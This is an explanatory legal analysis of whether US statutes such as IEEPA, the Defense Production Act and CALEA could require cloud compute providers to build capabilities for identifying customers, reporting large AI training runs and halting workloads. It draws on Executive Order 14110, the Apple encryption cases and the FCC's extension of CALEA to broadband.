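# US legal authority for imposing oversight capability duties on cloud compute providers

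## What a capability duty is, and who can impose one

Developers train the largest AI models in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips. Most developers cannot afford to build such facilities, so they rent computing power from compute providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which usually own or operate the data centers they use. Providers usually sell this computing power as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networking and runs its own software on it.

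A cloud provider can tell from its billing which customers buy computing on the scale a very large model needs, and it can cut off their service. Proposals to use this position to oversee AI range from checking customers' identities to halting a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. US law has a precedent in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which required telephone carriers to build the capability to intercept communications. Congress has not enacted an equivalent for compute providers. Presidents and agencies have instead relied on older statutes about emergencies, defense production and exports.

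### Four kinds of demand

A capability duty is a legal duty to build and maintain a technical means of oversight before anyone asks to use it. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips from a cloud provider for three months. Under a capability duty, the provider would need a working meter that detects when the customer starts a run above a certain size, or a working control that stops the run, even if no order ever came. The government could also impose other kinds of duty. A recordkeeping duty would require the provider to record the customer's name, payment details and hours of chip use, which it would show to nobody until an official with legal authority asked. A reporting duty would require the provider to tell an agency, unasked, that the customer had started such a run. A duty to assist would require it to help with a particular order, such as a warrant for the customer's account, as far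 as its existing tools allowed.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) studies compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies. It distinguishes record-keeping from reporting because a provider can often hold data internally and release it only in response to a warrant or similar legal demand. It proposes reserving unprompted reporting for cases such as a very large training run.

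The difference between a duty to help and a duty to maintain a capability matters because a company that receives an order can reply that it has no means of complying. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write new software to get past the lock on an iPhone, and Apple refused. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites that dispute as evidence of tension between the government's security priorities and the technology sector's views on privacy. A capability duty prevents that reply by requiring companies to have the means of complying before any order arrives. It also imposes a cost on every company it covers, including those that never receive an order.

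How much a provider would have to build depends on what the duty requires. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible" because providers already do it routinely, so a duty to be able to close accounts would write existing practice into law. They judge that providers currently cannot stop one particular model without looking directly at the customer's code or data, so a duty to recognize and stop a given model would require them to develop a new capability.

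### Where the legal power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The president can tell an agency how to use those powers and can delegate to it powers that a statute gives the president. Apart from the limited powers that come directly from the Constitution, an executive order cannot create authority over private companies that Congress has not granted.

Congress can write a duty into a dedicated statute and name the agency that will administer it. CALEA is one example, and the Bank Secrecy Act is another. Egan and Heim explain that US banks' customer checks are based on the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress later amended through the USA PATRIOT Act.

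An agency can also issue a rule under a general statute that Congress wrote in broad terms for a wider purpose. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department administers controls on exports of commercial and dual-use technology. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information from companies. Issuing a rule under an existing statute is quicker than passing a new one, but challengers can argue that Congress never meant the statute to apply so broadly.

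Emergency power is a separate route. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), a president may regulate transactions without a new vote in Congress, but only if the president has declared a national emergency and the transactions involve foreign interests.

The remaining way to impose a duty is to make it a condition of a license. Heim and colleagues suggest that security rules for compute providers could work like a bank charter, which a firm needs before it may accept federally insured deposits, or could be attached to a license to acquire specialized AI chips. Such a condition binds only companies that want the license, and a statute must first authorize the agency to grant or refuse it.

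Lawyers disagree about how far existing statutes reach. Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, placed the DPA, the export regulations and IEEPA among the most promising authorities. A Lawfare analysis of whether the president could mandate a vetting process for frontier models shortlisted the DPA, IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934, but dismissed all except the DPA. The two probably differ on IEEPA because they consider different tasks. IEEPA concerns foreign interests, so it gives little authority over American laboratories, which a vetting scheme would mainly cover, but it may give considerable authority over foreign customers of American data centers.

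Officials can also ask companies to act voluntarily. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes press reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and at first limit access to a smaller group of approved organizations. The law firm considers this, if the reports are accurate, a sign that oversight increasingly relies on existing authorities and informal coordination. But a company that agrees to a request takes on no legal duty, and other companies can decline.

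### Proposals for compute providers

Before the government had imposed anything of the kind, Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, in which a provider establishes who its customer is and who owns it. The scheme would apply only above a threshold of computation, which they suggested setting initially near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a count of operations, so they would not have to inspect the customer's data. Warnings would go off at, for instance, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and the provider would end access for any customer that reached it without completing the checks. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could direct a provider to "pause or cease" service to a violator. Providers would need to have the metering and the cut-off in place beforehand,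 so the proposal contains capability duties even though it does not use the term.

The scheme's legal basis is less secure than its engineering. Egan and Heim recommended that Commerce start with the executive order President Trump issued in January 2021 on the identity of IaaS customers. If that authority proved insufficient, they wrote, the president should consider a new order "explicitly granting authority" for the scheme. But a new order could give Commerce only powers that a statute had already given the president, and the banking rules on which they modeled the scheme came from Congress.

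In March 2024, Heim, Egan and colleagues expanded the proposal to four roles for providers. As a securer, a provider protects models and data from theft through physical, hardware and network security. They judge current defenses adequate against opportunistic attackers but not against well-resourced, persistent ones. As a record keeper, the provider stores information on customers and their usage, much of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is, determines whether a job is a large training run or the everyday running of a finished model, and estimates how many operations the job has used. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules.

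The DPA lets the government require information from companies for assessments of the industrial base, but the paper judges that this falls short of ongoing channels for sharing and verifying information. IEEPA offers broad control over foreign customers, but relying on it would require a permanent "national emergency" that critics could call overreach. The paper found "no explicit authority" to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model merely because it might later be misused, and the powers it reviewed did not apply to risks from models developed in the US. The government would need additional authorities to have providers halt training runs, and the paper concludes that new legislation is likely to be necessary.

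This is mainly a study of technical feasibility, and its legal passages are short. Bullock's memorandum reaches a similar view from the legal side, concluding that a robust oversight regime "would almost certainly require new legislation", although existing powers might achieve some of its goals. But that regime would track and license both frontier models and critical hardware. A narrower duty, such as keeping a working cut-off switch, might need less new legislation.

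### Executive Order 14110

President Biden put part of this program into effect on October 30, 2023, by signing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Two of the order's duties concerned compute, and each rested on a different statute.

Under the DPA, Commerce was to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce chose its own definition, a large cluster meant machines in a single data center, joined by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The same statute supported a duty on developers to report on their own models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the 10^20 threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would complete 10^26 operations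 in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. A cluster a quarter of that size would need about seven weeks. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model. Heim and colleagues noted that the cluster threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

Under IEEPA, Commerce was to propose regulations requiring US providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Provisionally, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described. Providers would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of their computing verified their own foreign customers and kept records of names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses used for access. The duty covered foreign cyber misuse and not other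 dangers from AI because it relied on an emergency that President Obama declared on April 1, 2015, in response to malicious cyber activity.

Biden told Commerce to "require" the DPA reports within 90 days but only to "propose" the IEEPA regulations, so the IEEPA part did not bind any provider until Commerce completed a rule.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, one of 78 orders and memoranda revoked by Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It instructed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy.

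Trump's revocation left the underlying powers in place. It disclaimed any effect on authority "granted by law" to an agency, and its list of revoked orders did not include his own 2021 order on IaaS customers. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on March 17, 2025, the White House reported that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect". A later president could use the same statutes to bring back similar duties. That is weak assurance for a provider deciding whether to spend money and engineering time on a new system, since Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. A durable duty is one that can survive a change of president, a court challenge and the expiry of the power it rests on.

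### Three test duties and five questions

Three duties show how far any of these powers reaches: identifying customers, reporting large training runs, and being able to stop a customer's workload on a lawful order. Each duty must be considered separately for foreign and American customers of the same US data center, because the law often differs between them even though the engineering is the same. Heim and colleagues (2024) read Executive Order 14110 and the rules Commerce proposed under it as pointing to these results.

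| Duty on the provider | Foreign customer | American customer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Yes, under IEEPA, including customers of foreign resellers | No |
| Report a large training run | Yes, under IEEPA | No; the developer reports its own run under the DPA |
| Be able to stop a workload on a lawful order | Only restrictions tied to malicious cyber activity; no explicit authority over frontier training as such | No |

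A reporting duty can imply a capability duty, since a provider cannot report a training run that it has no means of detecting. For a duty to stop workloads, someone must also have the legal power to order a stop, even if the provider has a perfect cut-off switch. Heim and colleagues list what was still missing: formal rules on when a developer may use compute at a given scale, official channels between regulators and providers, and a clear division of authority between government and industry.

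An analysis of each power must also establish whom it covers, what they must do, who enforces it, and what triggers and ends it. Coverage is difficult to settle because a company that trains models in its own data centers has no outside provider to check it. Heim and colleagues would count such internal use, so that a technology company could not avoid the duty by not classifying itself as a customer. On enforcement, Egan and Heim note that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and that banks largely ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting.

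The statutes differ most in what triggers their powers and when those powers end. The cluster reports required no declared emergency, while the duties concerning foreign customers relied on one declared eight years earlier. Most DPA powers expire unless Congress renews the act, so a duty based on them depends on Congress as well as on a president willing to use it.

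## CALEA: a statute that made carriers build interception capability

CALEA has no expiry date, and no president has to invoke it. For more than two decades before Congress passed it, carriers only had to assist with particular orders. The older assistance law still governs what a court can demand from a company that CALEA does not cover.

### Help on request

Congress set the rules for wiretaps in Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, which at first left open whether telephone companies had to help. In 1970 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a judge could not compel a company to assist with a wiretap without specific authority from Congress. Congress promptly supplied that authority in section 2518(4) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. If investigators ask, a judge who authorizes a wiretap must direct the carrier to provide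 the information, facilities and technical assistance they need to carry it out unobtrusively.

That duty covered interception, which at the time meant listening to a call. The Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co* (1977) concerned a pen register, a device that records the numbers a caller dials but not speech. In March 1976 a federal judge in New York authorized the FBI to use pen registers on two telephones at an address on East 14th Street, where agents suspected an illegal gambling business, and ordered the telephone company to help. The company told the FBI which wires served the two telephones and where they emerged from the cable. It refused to lease the spare lines that would have let agents run the devices from a distance, and suggested that they string their own cable from the apartment. Agents canvassed the neighborhood for four days and found nowhere to string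 a cable without alerting the suspects.

Since a pen register does not capture the contents of a call, Title III and its duty to assist did not apply. By five votes to four, the Court held that the judge could compel the company to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The majority noted that the suspects were using the company's facilities, that the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, and that it already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud. Under the order, the company would also be paid at prevailing rates for very little work, and the FBI had no other way to carry out the surveillance.

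The majority added that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties. It declined to say how far courts could enforce a general duty to help the police in other settings. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that federal courts have only limited jurisdiction and should respect that limit above all when they authorize secret invasions of privacy.

In 1976 the company already had everything the FBI wanted from it. It had spare lines, and the appeals court had described leasing them as a simple and routine procedure. The ruling therefore established that a court can sometimes make a company use its existing capabilities, but did not decide whether a court can make it build new ones.

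### Why the FBI wanted more

The surveillance on East 14th Street was possible because each telephone had its own pair of wires, which the company could point out to an agent. By the early 1990s carriers were moving to networks where this was often no longer true. A mobile phone has no wires to tap. Calls that a suspect forwards to another number may never reach the line that agents are monitoring. A digital link carries many conversations in one stream, and only the carrier's own equipment can readily separate them.

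The FBI maintained that a duty to assist could not solve this problem, because a carrier whose switches could not isolate one subscriber's calls was unable to help. A wiretap order lasts at most 30 days unless a judge extends it, which leaves very little time to redesign a telephone switch.

Magistrate Judge James Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, traces CALEA's purpose to the House of Representatives' report on the bill. Congress wanted to preserve the government's existing ability to intercept communications as carriers adopted digital and wireless transmission, call forwarding, speed dialing and conference calling. It also wanted to protect privacy and avoid holding back new services, which limited what it was willing to require. CALEA demanded less than a 1991 bill from then-Senator Joe Biden, which would have required companies to ensure that law enforcement could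 read the plain text of communications when it had legal authority.

### What carriers must be able to do

Congress enacted CALEA on October 25, 1994, and gave carriers four years to meet its central requirements. These appear in section 1002 of title 47, the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*. When the government has a court order or other lawful authorization, a carrier's equipment, facilities and services must be capable of:

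- isolating one subscriber's communications and letting the government intercept all of them, and nobody else's, during transmission;
- giving the government the call-identifying information that is reasonably available to the carrier, in a way that links it to the right call;
- delivering both in a format that the government can transmit to a place of its own, away from the carrier's premises;
- doing all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's communications and the secrecy of the interception.

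If a subscriber's call passes to another company's network and the original mobile carrier loses access to it, that carrier must also ensure that the government can learn which provider has taken over.

Section 1003 sets capacity requirements. The Attorney General estimates how many interceptions, pen registers and similar devices agencies may need to run at the same time, by location as far as practicable, and publishes the figures after public comment. Carriers must then be able to handle that number and expand to a stated maximum. A carrier that could isolate a single call, but only one at a time, might satisfy section 1002 and still fail section 1003.

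Congress also restricted use of the equipment. Section 1004 (*Systems security and integrity*) requires a carrier to ensure that interception on its switching premises can begin only with lawful authorization and through the deliberate action of one of its own employees. In practice, agents cannot start an interception themselves, so they bring the order to the carrier, an employee activates the interception, and the equipment sends the calls to the government. A law on halting AI workloads could divide control in the same way, by having the provider build the cut-off and have its own staff operate it.

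### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

CALEA divides its administration among the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Attorney General and the courts. The FCC also regulates telephone companies in other matters. Section 229, the U.S. Code's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act compliance* (2002), requires the FCC to issue the rules needed to implement the act. Carriers must send the FCC their internal policies for controlling interception and keeping records of it, and the FCC must review the policies and order changes to any that don't comply with its rules.

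The rules the FCC (1999) issued under this power required each carrier to appoint a senior officer or employee whom law enforcement could contact at any hour. The FCC declined to prescribe detailed internal procedures, saying its job was not to "micro-manage" the carriers' corporate policies.

Under section 1006, a government agency or anyone else who considers an industry technical standard deficient can also petition the FCC to set one by rule. The same section let carriers seek extensions of up to two years each for equipment they installed or planned to install before the capability requirements took effect. Under section 1008, a carrier can ask the FCC to find that compliance is not "reasonably achievable" for particular equipment. The FCC has a year to decide and must consider whether compliance would cause significant difficulty or expense for the carrier or its users.

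The Attorney General consults the industry on standards, publishes the capacity figures and can agree to pay some of the carriers' costs. If a carrier does not comply, the Attorney General can sue it in federal district court under 18 U.S.C. § 2522. A judge who has authorized a wiretap or pen register can also order compliance after finding that the carrier has not met its duties. Either kind of order can extend to the companies that make the carrier's equipment or provide its support services. Section 1005 separately requires those companies to supply the necessary features on time and at a reasonable charge, so a carrier cannot easily blame its supplier for failing to comply.

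Under section 1007, a court can order a carrier to comply only if it finds that law enforcement has no other technology, and no other carrier's facilities, reasonably available for the interception. It must also find that compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology, or would have been if the carrier had acted in time, so a carrier can't avoid an order by waiting until its equipment is too difficult to change. The court must then allow a reasonable time to comply, taking into account the carrier's good faith, its degree of fault and the effect on its business.

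The court can add a civil penalty of up to $10,000 a day, but only for days after it issues the order or after a later date it chooses. A carrier that ignored the act for years and then met the court's deadline would owe nothing under section 2522, although it might still face FCC action for breaking the agency's rules. A year of defiance would cost at most $3.65 million, a modest sum for a national carrier, so the order itself probably matters more than the penalty.

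### What the carriers received in return

Congress divided the cost of compliance between carriers and the government according to the age of the equipment. A court cannot make a carrier modify equipment it deployed on or before January 1, 1995, unless the government agrees to pay the reasonable costs or the carrier replaces or significantly upgrades the equipment. The carrier generally pays for newer equipment, but if the FCC finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable, the carrier is excused unless the Attorney General agrees to cover the extra cost. Common carriers can also ask the FCC to let them recover reasonable costs through their charges. A carrier that reports a shortfall in interception capacity counts as compliant with the capacity requirements until the Attorney General agrees to reimburse it for the work needed to meet them.

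Section 1002 also does not authorize law enforcement agencies to require a specific design or prohibit a feature or service. A carrier complies if it follows a standard published by an industry body, but it must still provide interception capability if no standard exists.

The arrangement was slow, and carriers and the government were still settling what compliance required seven years after Congress passed the act. The capability requirements took effect in October 1998, but the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999), which made the capabilities in an industry standard called J-STD-025 mandatory, did not appear until September 1999. In October 2001, a further FCC rule with the same title (2001) suspended a deadline for two more capabilities that the Justice Department and the FBI had sought. The FCC did this partly at the request of the wireless industry's trade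 association.

CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt a subscriber's communications, or to ensure that the government can, unless the carrier provided the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. Orenstein reads this as preventing the government from making carriers build a "back door" into the encryption they offer.

CALEA's largest concession was to limit which services it covered. Section 1002 exempts "information services" and equipment that supports private networks. *47 USCA s 1001*, the definitions section, also excludes companies from the term "telecommunications carrier" insofar as they provide information services. It defines an information service as one that offers a capability for generating, storing, processing or retrieving information, among other things, through telecommunications. The same section lets the FCC treat a switching or transmission service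 as a carrier if the service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and the public interest favors doing so. The FCC used this power in 2005 to cover broadband.

### The Apple cases of 2016

When investigators needed help from a company outside CALEA, they went back to the All Writs Act. Apple had complied with at least 70 requests to bypass a phone's passcode before the practice came into dispute in two cases, one in Brooklyn and one in California.

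In the Brooklyn case, drug enforcement agents had seized an iPhone 5s from Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine conspiracy. In October 2015 the government asked Orenstein to order Apple to unlock it. The phone ran iOS 7, an older operating system that Apple could already bypass. Orenstein declined to rule until he heard from Apple.

On February 16, 2016, while the Brooklyn judge was still considering the matter, a federal court in California acted on the government's application alone and issued an order about a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The phone ran iOS 9, and Apple had said that it could not bypass the passcode on iOS 8 or later. Unlike the Brooklyn request, which relied on a capability Apple already had, the order therefore required Apple to create new software, sign it and load it onto the phone so that the FBI could defeat the protections against guessing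 the passcode.

On February 29 Orenstein refused the Brooklyn request. He found that the order would aid the court's jurisdiction and was "necessary or appropriate" for that purpose, which satisfied two of the All Writs Act's three requirements. But he found that it did not meet the third, that an order be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The government argued that a court could issue any order that Congress had not explicitly or implicitly prohibited. Orenstein thought this would let judges give the executive powers that Congress had considered and withheld.

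He relied on CALEA in two ways. First, he wrote that even if the government's reading of the All Writs Act were correct, CALEA and related statutes formed a comprehensive scheme that said which companies must help investigators and how. Congress had exempted information services, and he thought Apple easily qualified as one because of products such as iTunes and iMessage. He therefore inferred that Congress, by imposing no duty on Apple, had decided to prohibit one, though he called this "a close call". Second, on his own, narrower reading of the All Writs Act, it was enough that Congress had considered the matter and not acted. The FBI had briefed Congress in 2009 on what it called "Going Dark", its growing difficulty accessing communications, and had drafted an amendment that would have extended CALEA to companies such as Apple. In 2015 the Deputy Attorney General and the FBI director asked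 Congress to legislate. On the day the government filed its Brooklyn application, the FBI director told a Senate committee that the administration was not then seeking legislation.

The government replied that CALEA was irrelevant because it concerned communications in transit, while Feng's phone held stored data. It also argued that CALEA governs what a provider must be able to do and does not limit a court's separate authority to obtain information under a warrant. It added that Congress can fail to pass a bill for many reasons, so its inaction proves little. The record Orenstein cited gives this last argument some support, because Congress had also not enacted three 2015 bills that would have barred the government from forcing a company such as Apple to give this kind of help.

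*New York Telephone* also supports the government's position. In that case, a wiretap statute did not regulate pen registers, and the Supreme Court refused to infer from it that judges lacked power over them. Orenstein answered that the Court had taken care to show that Congress approved of pen registers, and that he could find no similar approval for unlocking phones.

The government's position is stronger for the Brooklyn request than for the California one. A company that Congress has excused from building a capability in advance is not obviously excused from using its existing tools to help with one warrant. The California order required new engineering from a company that was probably exempt from CALEA's duty to build, so it came much closer to having a judge impose the kind of duty that Congress had withheld.

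Orenstein also held that he would refuse the order as a matter of discretion. The telephone company in 1976 had owned the facilities the suspects were using, but Apple had sold Feng his phone and no longer owned it. Apple was not a public utility, and the work would undermine a security feature it advertised. The government had also told another judge in the same district that it had technology to get past an iPhone passcode, so Orenstein did not accept that the government needed Apple's help.

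No appeals court settled the disagreement. The government took the Brooklyn case to a district judge, and in April Apple (2016) again argued that the request was inconsistent with CALEA. The government had already withdrawn its California request after getting into that phone with outside help, and it dropped the Brooklyn case later in April after someone supplied the passcode. Orenstein's ruling does not bind other judges. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption* concludes that the outcome of such requests will largely depend on whether the burden is unreasonable and whether the order is consistent with what Congress intended.

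A compute provider would be in a weaker position than Apple in one respect. Like the telephone company, it usually owns or operates the machines its customer uses, and Heim and colleagues found that providers already cut off accounts routinely. A court might therefore order a provider, in a suitable case, to suspend a customer using its existing controls. But the All Writs Act only supplements a power the court already has, so there must first be a warrant or some other proceeding for the order to support. The Act does not give judges a general power to make every provider install meters for possible future use.

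### CALEA and court orders compared

The five questions about coverage, duties, enforcement, trigger and end separate the two kinds of authority.

| Question | Order under the All Writs Act | CALEA |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | A company close enough to the matter before the court | Telecommunications carriers, with supporting duties for their suppliers; information services are exempt |
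| What must they do? | Help with a particular warrant or order, without an unreasonable burden | Maintain interception capabilities and enough capacity to use them |
| Who enforces it? | The court that issued the order | The FCC through its rules, and courts through orders and daily penalties |
| What triggers it? | A case before the court and a request for help | Operating as a carrier |
| What ends it? | Completion of the task or expiry of the order | Repeal or amendment by Congress, or an FCC exemption for a class of carriers |

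CALEA has lasted in large part because of its trigger. A carrier's duty does not depend on a president declaring an emergency or an official finding a particular threat, so it does not lapse when an emergency ends, and it needs no periodic renewal. The Government Publishing Office's March 2026 copy of section 1002 still contains the original requirements, which have been law under five presidents. Biden's reporting duties for AI, by comparison, ended with the order that created them.

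Congress also wrote the duties into the act itself and told the FCC that it "shall" make rules to implement them. A new administration could enforce them less vigorously, and the FCC could exempt a class of carriers after consulting the Attorney General, but neither could repeal section 1002. A carrier could challenge a particular FCC rule as going beyond the act, but it would have great difficulty arguing that Congress never authorized capability duties for carriers.

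The exemptions have the same protection. The FBI could not extend CALEA to Apple by changing its own policy, and its efforts to persuade Congress failed. CALEA also contains none of the three test duties, because it requires carriers to enable interception but not to verify customers' identities, report unusual use or stop a subscriber's calls. Applying its model to compute would therefore require different capabilities as well as wider coverage, and the FCC can alter the coverage only as far as the act's definition of a carrier allows.

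## How the FCC extended CALEA to broadband, and why cloud is harder

CALEA treats a company as a telecommunications carrier if it transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire", which roughly means selling that service to the general public. The definition also includes mobile telephone companies. Congress expected other companies to take over parts of the telephone network's work, so it added section 1001(8)(B)(ii), which lawyers call the substantial replacement clause.

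Under the clause, a company counts as a carrier if it provides a switching or transmission service, the service replaces "a substantial portion" of local telephone service, and treating the company as a carrier is in the public interest. It is a carrier only "to the extent" that its service qualifies, so CALEA can apply to one part of a business but not the rest.

CALEA's exclusion for information services, such as data storage and processing, is also partial, because it applies to a company only "insofar as" it provides them. Broadband seemed to be only partly excluded, because it comes with information services such as e-mail but also carries a subscriber's communications.

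### The 2005 order

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to declare that CALEA covered broadband and voice over internet protocol (VoIP) telephony. They complained that some providers had not built the means for interception and that this was compromising surveillance. The FCC had never used the substantial replacement clause. It proposed a rule and invited comments rather than issue an immediate declaration. More than 40 parties submitted comments, which ran to thousands of pages. The FCC adopted the rule in August 2005 and explained its reasoning in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005).

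The FCC began by interpreting the word "switching" to include routers and other equipment that direct packets of data to their destinations. Some commenters argued that in 1994 the word meant only circuit switching, in which a telephone exchange connects two lines for the length of a call. The FCC reasoned that, under this narrower reading, the clause would almost never cover the advanced digital services that had prompted Congress to pass CALEA.

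To decide whether a service replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service, the FCC asked whether it replaced a significant part of what an individual subscriber used to get from a telephone line. Some commenters thought the service also had to be in widespread use, but the FCC did not require that. In 1994 subscribers used a telephone line to make calls and to reach other services, including the internet by dial-up. Broadband had since replaced the line as the way to reach those services, and VoIP had replaced it for calls.

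The FCC assessed the public interest using three factors from the House report on CALEA: competition, new technology, and public safety and national security. It reasoned that covering every broadband provider would treat competitors alike and keep criminals from moving to a service that the police could not tap. It also noted that companies had kept building broadband networks in the year since it first proposed to cover them, so it did not expect the duty to hold back investment.

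CALEA's information services exclusion was the most difficult part. In 2002 the FCC had decided that cable broadband was purely an information service under the Communications Act, which defines the term in almost the same words as CALEA. It now concluded that CALEA allowed it to divide a single service into parts. The House report had said that CALEA covered the transmission of an e-mail but not its storage, and the redirection of a voicemail message but not the stored message. The FCC also treated the exclusion as an exception to a general rule and so read it narrowly.

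The resulting rule covered broadband providers that use their own facilities, but not a business that buys a connection for its customers to use on the premises. It also covered "interconnected" VoIP services, whose users can call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them. CALEA applied to every call on those services, even those that never touched the telephone network. A broadband provider still had no CALEA duties for its web hosting, e-mail storage or internet address lookup.

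Providers had until May 14, 2007, to comply. The FCC's second order, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), kept that date and required interim progress reports. It also gave the newly covered companies 90 days to meet the FCC's system security rules. The FCC left technical standards to the industry unless someone petitioned it to step in.

### American Council on Education v. FCC

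Universities and other groups challenged the 2005 order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled against them by two votes to one in June 2006, in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*. Judge David Sentelle wrote for the majority.

The challengers' main argument was that broadband was an information service, which CALEA excluded. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court had upheld the FCC's view that cable broadband was an information service under the Communications Act, and CALEA defined the term almost identically. The challengers also argued that because an information service by definition works "via telecommunications", every such service includes some transmission, and an agency that separates out the transmission leaves nothing that fits the definition.

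Sentelle replied that *Brand X* had upheld the FCC's reading of a different statute, the Communications Act, as a reasonable one, not as the only one possible. That Act has no substantial replacement clause. It also excludes information services altogether, while CALEA's "insofar as" suggests that a single service can be partly excluded and partly covered. Congress wrote CALEA to help law enforcement, whereas it amended the Communications Act in 1996 largely to reduce regulation.

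Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. Sentelle wrote for the majority that the court could not reject a reasonable reading in favor of an equally plausible or even a better one. He also relied on the replacement clause, in which Congress expressly left it to the FCC to find that a service qualifies.

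Senior Judge Harry Edwards, dissenting from Sentelle's opinion, called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". He agreed with the challengers that removing the transmission from an information service leaves nothing for the exemption to cover, and he tested this on the FCC's own example of e-mail storage. Storage considered apart from the network that carries the messages is not offered "via telecommunications", so it does not meet CALEA's definition of an exempt information service. Edwards thought the FCC could have used the replacement clause for VoIP, which does what a telephone does and which the FCC had not previously classified as an information service.

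He also objected that Congress would not have handed the FCC power over a new industry so quietly. He cited a 2000 Supreme Court case that stopped the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco, partly because of the economic and political significance of the authority the agency was claiming. He wrote that the FCC should lobby for a new statute if it wanted authority that Congress had withheld. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, took a similar view, telling the Associated Press that the decision stretched a law written for the telephone system of 1994 to cover the internet of 2006 (Yost 2006).

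Edwards had the stronger argument about the words "via telecommunications", since the majority never fully explained what they add once the transmission is removed. But his reading gave the replacement clause little effect on the internet, where most services combine transmission with some processing. The majority resolved the conflict by deferring to the FCC, which a court could not do today.

CALEA exempts private networks, and the FCC had said in a footnote that networks linking the members of an educational or research institution appeared to qualify. But where such a network connects to the internet, CALEA covers whoever provides the facilities that "support" the connection. The universities feared that the FCC would use that word to apply CALEA to their entire networks. The court held that it was too early to decide, because the order excluded private networks and the FCC had not tried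 to extend it to them. A university could sue if the FCC did.

### Could the FCC treat a compute provider as a carrier?

The FCC's broadband orders do not discuss renting processors, so whether CALEA covers cloud compute depends on whether their reasoning extends to it. The best argument for coverage starts with the provider's network. A customer who trains a model on rented chips sends in data and retrieves results, and the provider's routers direct this traffic. The FCC counts routers as switching equipment. It also found that VoIP companies provide switching even if they own no transmission lines.

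The lawyer could then argue that the provider's network replaces part of the telephone service. In 1994 a business could reach a distant computer by modem over a telephone line, and a cloud provider that sells a direct connection to its data center now supplies the same link. Under the FCC's functional test, it would not matter how many customers had switched. The exclusion would not prevent the FCC from covering this connection, because the FCC could treat it as transmission and leave the computing uncovered. To show that coverage serves the public interest, the lawyer could cite the "overwhelming importance" that the FCC gave in 2005 to law enforcement's need for interception.

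This argument might work for some of the connections that cloud companies sell. A cloud company that offered interconnected VoIP would certainly have CALEA duties for that product. But the argument does not extend to the processors, which are what matter for overseeing AI training.

A rented processor performs calculations and does not route anyone's communications. The chips in a training cluster do exchange data through high-speed switches, which could be called switching electronic communications. But these exchanges take place within a single customer's job, and they replace nothing that a telephone company ever sold. In 1994, a business could reach a distant computer over a telephone line, but the computer was not part of the telephone service. Many customers now use broadband instead of that line, and CALEA already covers their broadband providers.

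The exclusion is a further obstacle, because its definition lists both storing and processing information. Web hosting, which the FCC left outside CALEA in 2005, closely resembles IaaS, because in both a customer pays to keep data and run software on someone else's machines. Sentelle quoted the order's passage on web hosting to stress the "continued vitality" of the exclusion. To cover IaaS, the FCC would therefore have to depart from its 2005 reasoning and from a limit that the majority emphasized when it upheld the order.

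Edwards's argument about e-mail storage offers a possible way around the exclusion. If processing considered apart from the network is not offered "via telecommunications", it is not an information service and the exclusion does not apply. But to treat the company as a carrier, the FCC would still have to show that the processing was itself a switching or transmission service and that it replaced local telephone service, and it could probably show neither.

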